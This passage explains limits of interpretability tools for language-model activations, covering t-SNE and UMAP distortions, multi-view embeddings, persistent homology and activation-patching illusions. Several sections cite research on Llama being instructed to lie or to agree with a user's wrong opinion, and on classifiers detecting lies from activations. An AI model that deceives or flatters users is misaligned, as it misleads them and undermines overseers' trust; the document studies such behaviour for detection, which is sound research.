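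The formula in step 4 has a heavy tail, meaning that similarity falls slowly with distance. Two dots have one hundredth of the maximum similarity when they are about 10 units apart, compared with about 3 units for the bell-shaped curve exp(−r²/2). A point in a high-dimensional space can have far more close neighbours than fit around a dot on a page, and the heavy tail makes room for them by pushing less similar pairs further apart. This also widens the gaps between clusters.

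The t-SNE loss function gives a large penalty when likely neighbours end up far apart, but a fairly small one when unrelated points end up close together. A t-SNE map can contain tears, where true neighbours are separated, as well as false neighbours, while an orthographic view can contain only false neighbours.

### How UMAP differs

UMAP, which Leland McInnes, John Healy and James Melville published in 2018, connects each activation only to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default. A neighbour at distance d gets the weight

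exp(−(d − ρᵢ)/σᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and σᵢ again adapts to how crowded the region is. The nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1, however far away it is. The program then pulls connected dots together and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart. In t-SNE, the similarities of all pairs must add up to 1, so moving one dot changes every similarity. UMAP has no such total, which helps it to run quickly on large data sets.

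Both methods adjust their scale from point to point, so cluster sizes and gap widths are hard to interpret. Both also obscure outliers, because even a very isolated point has neighbours that pull it in. Bergam and colleagues proved that no finished t-SNE map of a large data set can separate one point from the others by more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest of the map, assuming the rest is at least one unit wide. In practice, the limit is much tighter. When they plotted 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the others. In the same way, a t-SNE map could hide the extremely long activations that Ning and colleagues found at the first position of a text.

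### Why two maps are not two views

The t-SNE loss depends on the map only through the distances between dots, so rotating or reflecting the map doesn't change it. The map's horizontal axis therefore doesn't correspond to any direction in activation space. Two t-SNE maps also can't be called perpendicular, because they have no projection matrices to compare. A computer can still match tokens between the maps by their labels, but it can't add up their positions to recover the activations.

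A dot's position also depends on all the other points. Dennig and Keim (2026), in *Local Neighborhood Instability in Parametric Projections*, note that t-SNE and UMAP have to recompute the whole map when new data arrive. A single extra point can change the map completely. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map but remained clear in the PCA plot. In so many dimensions, two points in a round cloud are about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the centre, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others.

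One remedy is to train a neural network to imitate a finished map, so that it can place new points without moving the old ones. Near any one point, the network behaves roughly like a linear projection, usually a slanted and stretched one, so it has viewing directions in a limited sense, but they change from place to place. The network can also be unstable. Dennig and Keim added noise to images of handwritten digits, weak enough that the digits stayed recognisable. With a small network that imitated UMAP, 29 per cent of the noisy copies landed closer to the reference image of another digit than to that of their own. Penalising abrupt changes during training reduced this to 0.6 per cent.

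Running t-SNE again with the same settings doesn't add a view either. The probabilities in steps 1 to 3 are the same in every run, and only the starting positions and other random choices differ. Agreement between two runs shows that the optimisation is stable but provides no new information about the data.

### Clusters from nearly uniform distances

Bergam and colleagues prove that a gap in a t-SNE map, unlike a gap in an orthographic view, guarantees almost nothing about how well separated the clusters are in the original data.

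Their proof starts from a property of step 1. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), so the fraction stays the same. Suppose a point has neighbours at distances 1 and 2. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes the distances to about 10.05 and 10.20. The farther neighbour was twice as far away as the nearer one and is now only 1.5 per cent farther, but t-SNE gives each neighbour the same probability as before.

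A set of points with these new distances always exists. We can construct it by giving each point its own new axis, perpendicular to all the other axes, and moving the point √(C/2) along it. Each point in a pair then adds C/2 to the squared distance between them, for a total increase of C.

The theorem measures clustering with the silhouette score. For each point, a is the average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the data set's score is the average over all points. A score of 1 means perfect clusters and 0 means no separation. For any clustered data set and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, the theorem provides an "impostor" data set with ε times the original score and exactly the same possible t-SNE maps.

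For example, a data set with half its points at one place and half at another, 1 unit away, has a silhouette score of 1. Adding 49 to every squared distance between points puts points from the same group 7 units apart and points from different groups 7.07 units apart, which lowers the score to 0.01. Both data sets can produce the same t-SNE map, with each group on a single spot.

When all the distances between points are nearly equal, tiny differences among them determine the whole map. Any map that t-SNE can produce can also come from a data set whose distances are arbitrarily close to equal. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the squared distances by at most 1 per cent. t-SNE produced very different maps depending on the change, and UMAP was just as unstable on the same data sets. In another test, they made an impostor data set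 from measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and its t-SNE map was almost indistinguishable from that of the real data. UMAP also kept the clusters but arranged them differently. UMAP subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour, which removes much, but not all, of a constant added to the distances.

An exact impostor for n points can need n − 1 dimensions. A sample of up to 769 activations from GPT-2 small could have one in the same 768-dimensional space, but a set as large as Ning and colleagues' 131,072 activations generally couldn't. Researchers also often run PCA before t-SNE, which breaks the exact equality. In tests on 1,000 points, however, very different cluster strengths still gave similar maps after PCA.

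The theorem doesn't show that the clusters in t-SNE maps are usually false. An impostor keeps the order of all the distances, so it still has the groups, though they are much less distinct. A low silhouette score can also understate real structure. In the earlier example of two clusters in 768 dimensions, with centres 6 units apart and a standard deviation of 1, two points are typically 39.2 units apart within a cluster and 39.6 units apart across clusters. The score is only about 0.01, although a view along the right direction separates the clusters almost perfectly. Noise spread over many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE can cancel out such a constant. This property exaggerates weak clusters, but it can also help t-SNE find real ones in noisy data. To find out which has happened, a researcher has to measure distances in the full space or use other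 tools, such as topological measurements.

### What repeated runs can test

In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) measured how much UMAP maps change between runs. They ran UMAP with its default settings on 31 data sets, 1,000 times on each set with fewer than 100,000 points and fewer times on larger sets. They then aligned the maps and measured how far the points had moved.

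The dots moved much more between runs in some data sets than in others. In one data set, made of circles in three dimensions, even the number of visible clusters changed from run to run, so two analysts using identical settings could have reached different conclusions. Taking each dot's median position over all the runs revealed the clusters in the original data.

For points drawn from a single three-dimensional Gaussian cloud, the map from one UMAP run looked almost the same as the median of 1,000 runs. Both showed dense and sparse patches that the Gaussian distribution doesn't have. Any finite sample has some clumps by chance, and UMAP reproduced them each time because every run used the same sample. An analyst who reran UMAP as a check would have become more confident in a false pattern.

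Nylund and colleagues therefore suggest adding a little noise to the data or leaving out some points before each run, then taking the median map. Adding 1 or 5 per cent noise reduced the false patterns without much effect on the usual quality scores. More noise made the maps worse at showing close neighbours but often better at showing the overall layout. A median map can still hide disagreement between runs, so they also tried drawing an ellipse around each dot to show how far it moves. Their stability tests covered only UMAP, and they haven't yet tested whether these displays help people avoid mistakes.

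Slightly altered copies of a dataset still come from one sample, so they share many of its chance patterns. With a language model, a researcher can run new passages through the network and make a new map. The points in the two maps don't correspond one to one, but a cluster that reappears with the same kinds of token is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. The gap around it could still be exaggerated, because new data don't remove a distortion that the mapping method introduces every time.

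### Linked maps of a language model's layers

Showing what the full space looks like on a map can also make the map safer to interpret. LayerFlow, a program by Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues (2025), does this for BERT, an older language model from Google. The user picks a word, and the program collects its activations from many sentences. It draws one map per layer, side by side, with lines that follow each occurrence of the word from layer to layer. The maps can use PCA, UMAP or Aligned UMAP, a version of UMAP that keeps points in similar positions from one map to the next.

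Several additions show where a map may be wrong. The program finds clusters in the full space and outlines them on the map, draws lines between each point and its nearest neighbours in that space, and displays the full-space distances as a coloured grid. It also scores each point by how many of the points near it on the map belong to a different full-space cluster, and by how many members of its own cluster are not nearby on the map.

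A computational linguist tried the program on three words. For "strike", many of the nearest-neighbour lines in the PCA plots ran between separate clusters, while Aligned UMAP showed three clusters that mostly agreed with the full space. For "cell", the scores suggested a problem in the Aligned UMAP maps, but the linguist traced it to the clustering step, which had merged three meanings that the map kept apart. The PCA plots supported this reading. The first component separated mobile phones from the other meanings, and in some early layers the second separated biological cells from prison cells. Because a PCA plot is an orthographic view, a separation there is also present in the full space. (LayerFlow can also shift clusters vertically to make its connecting lines easier to follow, so the reader should check such a separation in the unshifted plot.)

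In the early layers, the activations for the word "post" were all very similar, and the clustering step put nearly all of them in one group, but Aligned UMAP still drew several distinct clusters. Many nearest neighbours were in different clusters on the map. Enlarging a real but faint difference, as in an impostor data set, wouldn't cause this on its own, because it keeps the order of distances. The linguist concluded that checking a map takes several kinds of evidence. The study is a demonstration with one main user, so it doesn't show how often the additions prevent errors.

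### Building a solid from sets of distances

LayerFlow links its maps by following the same points, but the maps have no common geometry. Multi-Perspective Simultaneous Embedding (MPSE), a method by Hossain, Huroyan and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Perspective, Simultaneous Embedding*, gives them one. (An embedding here is a set of positions for the items.) The input is several tables of distances between the same items. Dₖ(i, j) is the distance between items i and j in table k, and each table gets a viewing plane with projection matrix Pₖ. The program looks for three-dimensional positions xᵢ that make the following sum as small as possible:

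S = Σₖ Σᵢ﹤ⱼ (Dₖ(i, j) − ‖Pₖxᵢ − Pₖxⱼ‖)²

Each term compares a distance in a table with the distance between the same two items in the matching view. In the fixed version, the user supplies the planes and the program moves only the points. In the variable version, the program also turns the planes, and after each step it replaces each matrix with the nearest matrix with perpendicular rows of length one. Neither version is guaranteed to find the best solution.

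The first test was inspired by a sculpture by James Hopkins that looks like a 1, a 2 or a 3 from different sides. The researchers took 1,000 points from a picture of each digit and numbered them from top to bottom, so that matching points had similar heights. The remaining error was 0.001 with fixed planes and 0.07 with variable ones, on a scale where 0 is a perfect fit and 1 is the error of an object with all its points in one place. Since the fixed planes were also available to the variable version, its larger error must come from an incomplete search, not from a conflict between the digits.

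The method also applies to relationships that have no physical shape. Hossain and colleagues used it on marriages and loans between leading families in 15th-century Florence, assigning shorter distances to families with more ties. The errors were 0.75 for the marriage view and 0.81 for the loan view, compared with 0.70 and 0.65 for separate flat maps. Most of the error was therefore present even when the two relationships did not have to share an object. All four errors are high, so none of these pictures represents the distances accurately.

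### Matching neighbours instead of distances

*ENS-t-SNE* (Miller, Huroyan and colleagues, 2022) keeps the three-dimensional object and the planes but replaces the squared mismatch with the t-SNE loss, summed over the views. Each view is an orthographic view of the object, with its dots arranged as in a t-SNE map.

One of its examples uses 344 penguins and two tables of distances between them. The first is based on four body measurements, and the second contains 0 for two penguins of the same sex and 1 otherwise. The object has six clusters, one for each combination of species and sex. One view merges them into three clusters by species, and the other merges them into two by sex. An ordinary t-SNE map also has six clusters, but it puts the males and females of one species far apart.

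The researchers compared ENS-t-SNE with MPSE on three data sets. The table gives the trustworthiness score, which is 1 if a picture has no false neighbours. Each cell lists the score for ENS-t-SNE first and MPSE second.

| Data | First view | Second view | Whole object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins | 0.991 / 0.939 | 0.765 / 0.764 | 0.985 / 0.985 |
| Cars | 0.991 / 0.963 | 0.995 / 0.986 | 0.975 / 0.985 |
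| Foods | 0.985 / 0.939 | 0.997 / 0.894 | 0.960 / 0.985 |

ENS-t-SNE produced better two-dimensional views than MPSE, but MPSE's three-dimensional embedding was better for the car and food data. Miller and colleagues note that different random starts give different embeddings, and that they know of no study testing whether people find these embeddings easier to use than separate maps.

The method works well for two or three views and gets worse as more are added. One test randomly divided 400 points into two groups, with a separate division for each view. Geometry limits perfect separation in this test to three views. A straight line that separates the two groups in a view corresponds to a plane through the three-dimensional object. Three planes can cut space into eight regions, enough for all eight combinations of groups, but four planes make at most 15 regions, one fewer than the 16 combinations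 require.

### Recovering an object that exists

*3DMPE* (Huroyan, Rahat-uz-Zaman and Kobourov, July 2026) uses the same approach to recover a real solid object from several flat views, allowing for points that are hidden in some of them. It includes a term in the MPSE sum only if both points are visible in that view. The input must specify which dots in different views are the same point.

The researchers tested 3DMPE on computer models of eight kinds of object, using 2,048 points and four views. They measured error with the Chamfer distance, which adds up the squared distances from each point to the nearest point of the other shape. A simple alternative that averages the tables of distances and fits one object to the result had a mean error of 4.82. 3DMPE reduced this to 2.84 when it also had to estimate the planes. With known planes, the eight errors average 1.38, although the paper reports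 a mean of 1.56. With unknown planes, the improvement varied a lot between objects, with the error falling from 5.70 to 0.39 for a sofa but only from 7.47 to 6.36 for a lamp.

Reconstructions were poor with fewer than three views, and four or five were usually enough. The method tolerated wrong matches as long as the mismatched points were close together on the object. Standard software found too few matches in photographs for a good result.

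### What the solid represents

3DMPE can be checked against the true object. The data on penguins and Florentine families have no such object, and the program makes one to fit the views. Finding one is therefore not evidence that the data share a hidden shape. When 400 points were randomly grouped in three unrelated ways, ENS-t-SNE still found an object with a clean view of each grouping. In the penguin example, the second view separates the sexes because the researchers supplied the sexes as distances.

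With only two views and free planes, even the shape of the object is partly arbitrary. The two planes meet along a line, and the views have to match only in positions along that line. The angle between the planes can change without changing either view if the points move to compensate. Suppose two families are 1 unit apart in both views, each time at right angles to the shared line. In the object, they could be 1.4 units apart if the planes are perpendicular, or 3.9 if the planes meet at 30 degrees. In Hossain and colleagues' object, the Medici were on average 2.87 units from the other families and the Strozzi 4.05, which they interpret as a sign of the Strozzi's weaker overall position. The views do show that the Strozzi were less central in loans than in marriages, but the three-dimensional distances depend on an angle that the data don't determine. A third view from a different direction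 usually fixes the angle, which helps explain why 3DMPE requires at least three.

Error that remains after fitting is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the views conflict, that the search stopped too early, as with the digits, or that three dimensions are too few. The closed curve (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t), plotted in its first two coordinates and then in its last two, is an example of the third case. Both plots are accurate, but no three-dimensional object can have both as orthographic views, because the position along the line shared by the two view planes would have to go back and forth once per circuit for one view and twice for the other. In four dimensions, the original curve fits both plots exactly. However, any two plots with matched points can be fitted exactly in four dimensions, by joining each point's coordinates from the two plots. A perfect fit is therefore informative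 only if the object has fewer dimensions than the views have coordinates in total.

Three perpendicular two-dimensional views of GPT-2 small's activations contain six independent coordinates, so fitting them into one three-dimensional object would usually introduce errors that the original plots didn't have. A better test of such an object is to build it from some of the views and check whether it predicts another. A sofa reconstructed from four sides should look right from a fifth, but an object built from data on marriages and loans may have no side that shows political alliances.

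Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing High-Dimensional Graph Embeddings via Informed Multi-View Projections*, work in the opposite order. They first place the items of a network in up to ten dimensions, then search for flat views that are easy to read. In a network of football teams, some groups are clear from one direction and disappear from another. The layout is itself a construction, but it stays the same for every view, so the views differ only in the direction of projection. Activations already have fixed positions in their own space, so a researcher can choose views of them in the same way without building a solid.

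## Checks that do not depend on the picture

A ring of dots on a plot can suggest that the activations form a ring in the full space, that activations from other texts would form one too, and that the model uses the ring to produce its answers. These claims are separate, because a ring can appear in one sample and not in the next, and a ring that appears in every sample can still have no effect on the output. Researchers need measurements in the full space to test the first claim, new inputs to test the second, and experiments on the running model to test the third.

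### Distances and angles in the full space

The simplest way to avoid projection errors is to measure first and project afterwards. The formula for the angle θ between two directions u and v is the same in 768 dimensions as in two:

cos θ = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The directions (1, 0, 3) and (1, 0, −3) coincide in a view that drops the third coordinate. In the full space, their cosine similarity is −0.8, so the angle between them is about 143 degrees.

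*Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses plots only as illustrations. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B true and false statements, sometimes with an instruction to answer honestly and sometimes with an instruction to lie. At each layer, they found a true–false direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, separately for honest and lying runs. On plots of the first two principal components, the two directions start out parallel and turn until they are almost opposite. They measured the turn using every coordinate of the activations. Their rotation score is the largest fall in the cosine between the two directions from any layer in the first half of the network to any layer in the second half, so 0 means no turn and 2 means a complete reversal.

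The average score was 1.45 for lying and 1.40 for a task about left and right from another person's viewpoint. Scores this high almost never occurred in 10,000 repetitions with shuffled labels. When the instruction was to agree with a user's wrong opinion, the score was 1.16, but shuffled labels scored at least as high about 63 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues still describe this case as a rotation, which their test doesn't support. Hallucination, which they included as a case where no rotation should occur, scored only 0.88 but passed the test. Taking the largest fall among many pairs of layers will produce some fall even between meaningless directions, so a full-space measurement needs a null test as much as a plot does.

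### Finding a ring from distances alone

Persistent homology is a method for detecting clusters, loops and hollows from a table of distances. *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (Damrich, Berens and Kobak, 2023) uses a version that joins every pair of points no more than τ apart and fills in every triangle that has all three sides. As τ increases from zero, the computer records the values at which each hole appears and disappears. The difference between them is the hole's persistence. A long-lived hole probably reflects the shape of the data, and short-lived ones usually come from chance gaps between points.

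If six points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 1 apart, points two steps apart are √3 (about 1.73) apart, and opposite points are 2 apart.

1. While τ is below 1, there are six separate points.
2. At τ = 1, six edges form a hexagon. No three points are all within 1 of each other, so the hexagon stays empty and there is a loop.
3. At τ = 1.73, each point also joins the points two steps away. A large triangle on alternate corners fills the middle, three narrow triangles fill the rest, and the loop disappears.

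The loop's persistence is 0.73. With twelve points on the same circle, the loop appears at 0.52 and still disappears at 1.73, so its persistence rises to 1.21. But adding one point at the centre of the original six removes the loop. The added point is at distance 1 from every corner, so at τ = 1 six triangles fill the hexagon as soon as it forms.

Persistent homology uses only the distances between points, so it gives the same result whether a circle lies flat on a page or at an angle across 768 dimensions. For the seven days of the week, it would need 21 distances. If the days were all equally far apart, every edge and triangle would appear at the same distance threshold τ, so there would be no loop at any τ, even though some two-dimensional projection would still show a ring.

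Noise is a serious weakness of checks based on distances between points. Damrich and colleagues placed a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every coordinate. This adds about 2 × 50 × 0.25² = 6.25 to each squared distance, so opposite points on the circle end up about 3.2 apart, and points that started in the same place end up about 2.5 apart. These distances were so similar that the true loop no longer stood out from accidental ones. UMAP and t-SNE still showed the ring because they largely cancel a constant added to every squared distance. A principal-component plot should show it too, since the two directions of the circle have nine times the variance of any other.

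As a remedy, Damrich and colleagues propose linking each point to its nearest neighbours and measuring distance by how long a random walk along the links takes to get from one point to another and back. Many routes contribute to this distance, so a few stray links across the ring have little effect on it. With this distance, persistent homology found the circle. Finding no loop in noisy activations with ordinary distances is only weak evidence against a ring.

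### Clusters from layer to layer

*HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) applies persistent homology to classifier activations, but tracks only clusters, not loops. As τ rises, points merge into groups, and a group that stays separate over a long range of τ is a distinct cluster. The program outlines these clusters on a plot of the first two principal components. It finds them using distances in the full space, so a poor view can make two outlines overlap but can't change which points belong to each cluster.

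One clustering check was run on an image classifier with 200 photographs from ten classes. Homogeneity was measured as the share of images that fell in the cluster containing the most images of their class. It stayed near its minimum of 0.05 through the early and middle layers, then rose to 0.77 at layer 10 and 0.87 at layer 11.

The real change may be more gradual. The program uses the class labels to choose τ, maximising a score that weights homogeneity at 0.3 and purity at 0.7. (Purity is the share of images that belong to the majority class of their cluster.) Leaving all 200 images separate gives perfect purity and a score of 0.715. A clustering with a purity of 0.6 and a homogeneity of 0.8 scores only 0.66, so the program would leave the images separate instead. A layer that partly separates the classes can therefore look as if it doesn't separate them.

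### One direction, several meanings

Distances, angles and loops all describe one set of activations. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) showed how much an interpretation can depend on the choice of set. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues recorded BERT's final-layer activation, a list of 768 numbers, for about 625,000 sentences from four sources. For a chosen coordinate, or neuron, they listed the ten sentences from each source with the highest values and looked for what the sentences had in common.

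For neuron 221, the top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described historical events. In the top sentences from novels, characters took objects out of pockets and briefcases. The model was the same in all three tests.

Two people judged each list without knowing whether it contained top sentences or random ones. Both saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the lists for neurons, 82 per cent of those for random directions, and 14 per cent of those made of random sentences. A random direction therefore seemed as meaningful as a neuron. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

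Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to geometry. Sentences with similar content have nearby activations, so the ten sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. Each source occupies its own region of the space, so the neighbourhood at the far end differs between sources. Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Within a single source, the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased for about 27 per cent of the word–neuron pairs tested. It changed in the same direction in all four sources for only 1.6 per cent, still far more than chance would produce.

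More two-dimensional views of the same sample can't show whether a coordinate means the same thing in other data. Suppose questions about songs lie at (3, 0) and other questions at (0, 0), while in a second source, sentences with dates lie at (3, 5) and the rest at (0, 5). Someone who has only the questions will conclude that the first coordinate stands for songs. The second coordinate is zero for every question, so neither two-dimensional views nor full-space measurements of the questions can show what happens when it is 5. Even 384 perpendicular views, enough to cover all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's activations, recover only the recorded activations.

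Models newer than BERT have similar problems. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed lies by the path of a model's activations through its layers. The classifier was right 90 per cent of the time on new statements with the same kinds of instruction. Accuracy fell to 68 per cent when the model played roles, such as a salesperson, that gave it a reason to mislead but no instruction to lie. Guessing would score about 33 per cent, so part of the pattern did carry over. Yang and colleagues also cite work by Lampinen and colleagues from January 2026, in which statements moved from the false side of a direction to the true side as a conversation went on. Holding back sentences from one dataset is therefore a weak test of whether a shape persists, and also changing the source of the text and the situation makes it stronger.

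### Structure that the model ignores

A shape can be real, and appear in every dataset, without the model using it. In January 2025, a group of interpretability researchers argued that this is a general problem for methods that examine one layer's activations in isolation, including PCA and sparse autoencoders. Such methods find patterns that help describe the recorded points (features of the activations), which may differ from the quantities that the model's later layers compute with (features of the model).

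Suppose a network receives two numbers and processes each independently, but the data were generated so that each pair lies on a complicated curve. The curve will still appear in the network's activations.

Another example is a layer of ten neurons that approximates x². Neuron i computes aᵢ = max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ), and the output is a weighted sum c·a. As x varies, the activations trace a bent path through as many as ten dimensions, and a few plots of principal components could show this path clearly. But the output depends only on how far the activation extends along c, and the shape of the path does not identify that direction.

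Two descriptions can also fit the same activations equally well. Suppose a model represents red and blue squares and circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder can describe each object with two active directions, one for colour and one for shape, or with a single direction for a combination such as "red square". Training favours fewer active directions, so the autoencoder will tend to learn the combinations.

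Other researchers replied that these examples show what can go wrong, not that it usually does. They argued that activations are a sensible place to start because they contain what the later layers have to work with. They added that a description in terms of red squares is useful to people even if the model handles colour separately, and that the effect of "red" can be worked out from the effects of red squares and red circles. The original group answered that the raw coordinates contain the same information, and nobody considers them an explanation. They also argued that if researchers have to consult later layers to choose the right description, activations alone were not enough.

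The reply is a reason to start with activations, but a plot of them alone still can't show what the model uses. For that, researchers need to look at what happens downstream. In the x² example, the gradient of the output with respect to the activations (how fast the output changes as each neuron's value changes) is exactly c, the direction that PCA misses. Researchers can also edit an activation and see whether the output changes, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the character count.

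### Edits that create their own effect

An edit can change the output by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this for subspace patching. In this kind of experiment, a researcher runs the model on two inputs, takes one activation's position along a direction v of length one, and copies it into the other:

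h_new = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

The paper's example is a network that returns its input. It turns x into three hidden numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first hidden number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero. The third varies with the input and determines the output.

Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

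1. The positions along v are 5/√2 and 1/√2, a difference of 4/√2.
2. Multiplying this difference by v gives (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding that to the original activation, (1, 0, 1), gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The network now behaves as if its input were 5, even though the third number, which carries the input, hasn't changed. So v only seems to carry the input. The first number supplied the difference between the two inputs, and the second turned that difference into an effect. Patching either the first or the second alone would leave the output at 1.

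Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. In their prompts, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". Earlier work had traced the task to attention heads in several layers and found no significant role for the MLP of layer 8, a block of 3,072 neurons that processes each token separately. Makelov and colleagues used an optimiser to find the direction among these neurons that best switched the answer when they patched in activations from a prompt with the names in the other order.

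Each layer's MLP has 3,072 dimensions but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of those dimensions have no effect on later layers. The researchers split their direction into a part that lies in these dimensions and a remainder, then patched only the remainder.

| What the researchers patched | Fall in the preference for the right name | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 neurons | −8% | 0% |
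| The direction found among them | 47% | 4% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 14% | 0.2% |
| A direction in the full activation after layer 8 | 141% | 75% |

A fall of 100 per cent means that the model no longer prefers either name, and a negative figure means that its preference for the right name grew. Patching the whole block slightly strengthened that preference, but patching one direction inside the block removed almost half of it. Most of the effect of patching that direction disappeared without the ignored part, even though the ignored part can't influence the output by itself. The ignored part supplied the difference between the prompts, as the first number did in the small network.

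### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so it isn't suspicious for a useful direction to include some of that variation. Several of them had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used.

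They also count a 4 per cent switching rate as finding nothing. The other measure can be misleading, because a drop in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a fall of about 50 per cent without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended that measure, arguing that several components share the task, so three with an effect of this size could together switch the answer.

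In the small network, the true carrier of the signal, the third number's direction, passes the test if the vector left after removing the ignored part is scaled to length one, as the patching formula assumes. The patched output is then still 5. Wu and colleagues object that the output falls to 1.8, so the test would reject the true carrier, but they used a vector of length 0.45. The misleading direction v also passes, because the network has only one output, and removing the ignored part from any direction that affects it leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1). The example shows how the effect arises, but it is too small to show whether the test can detect it.

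Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if someone rotates the axes of the hidden layer, v can carry the signal and the other directions can become the odd ones. Calling v misleading therefore requires some other reason to treat the three hidden numbers as separate units. GPT-2 provides such a reason because its attention heads and MLPs are separate parts of the network, and patching the whole MLP had little effect.

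The two groups' measurements largely agree. Wu and colleagues also found that a direction in the full activation after layer 8 switched 70 per cent of answers, while one in the MLP switched only 4 per cent. Whatever the effect is called, an edit that depends on a normally inactive direction is poor evidence about how the model works in an ordinary run.

### Keeping edits realistic

Patching combines coordinates from two different activations, and the result may lie where no natural activation does. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate of (1, 0) and the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. The paper proves that coordinate patching can leave any shape except a box aligned with the axes, and it reports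 a similar drift with three common methods on real models.

Moving an activation outside its natural range can be harmless, for example if the change lies entirely in directions that later layers ignore. It can also activate a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a network with a unit that computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is zero for all four natural activations, two from class A and two from class B. Adding the difference between the class averages to one of the B activations, (0, 0, 1, 0), gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit's value rises to 0.5, and this alone switches the network's answer to A.

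In the same network, the average of the two A activations scores zero and counts as B. This is a reason for caution about experiments that replace part of an activation with an average, as the weekday intervention did.

One safeguard is to measure how unusual an edited activation a is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, records the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of natural activations and calculates

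D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

By default, the check flags activations with a Mahalanobis distance D above 2. That limit makes sense in one dimension, where about 95 per cent of normally distributed values fall within it. In 768 dimensions, a typical natural activation has a D of about 28, so by this formula a limit of 2 would flag nearly all of them. A better limit would come from the D values of natural activations that weren't used to calculate the mean μ and covariance Σ.

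Grant and colleagues search for a direction using a penalty that keeps edited activations close to natural ones with the same values of the relevant variables. On artificial data, this reduced the mismatch between edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. They also recommend testing each edit in different contexts, since an edit that seems harmless in one may change the output in another. Nobody can test every context, however, and a smaller mismatch doesn't guarantee that the edit works through the model's usual mechanism.

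Even a realistic edit may not show whether a shape affects the model's behaviour. Yang and colleagues replaced the outputs of a few attention heads during honest runs with those heads' average outputs from lying runs. The model's answers shifted towards lies and its true–false direction rotated, while replacing the same number of random heads had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that the rotation and the lying have a common cause, not that the rotation produces the lie. Testing whether it does would require rotating the direction while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.
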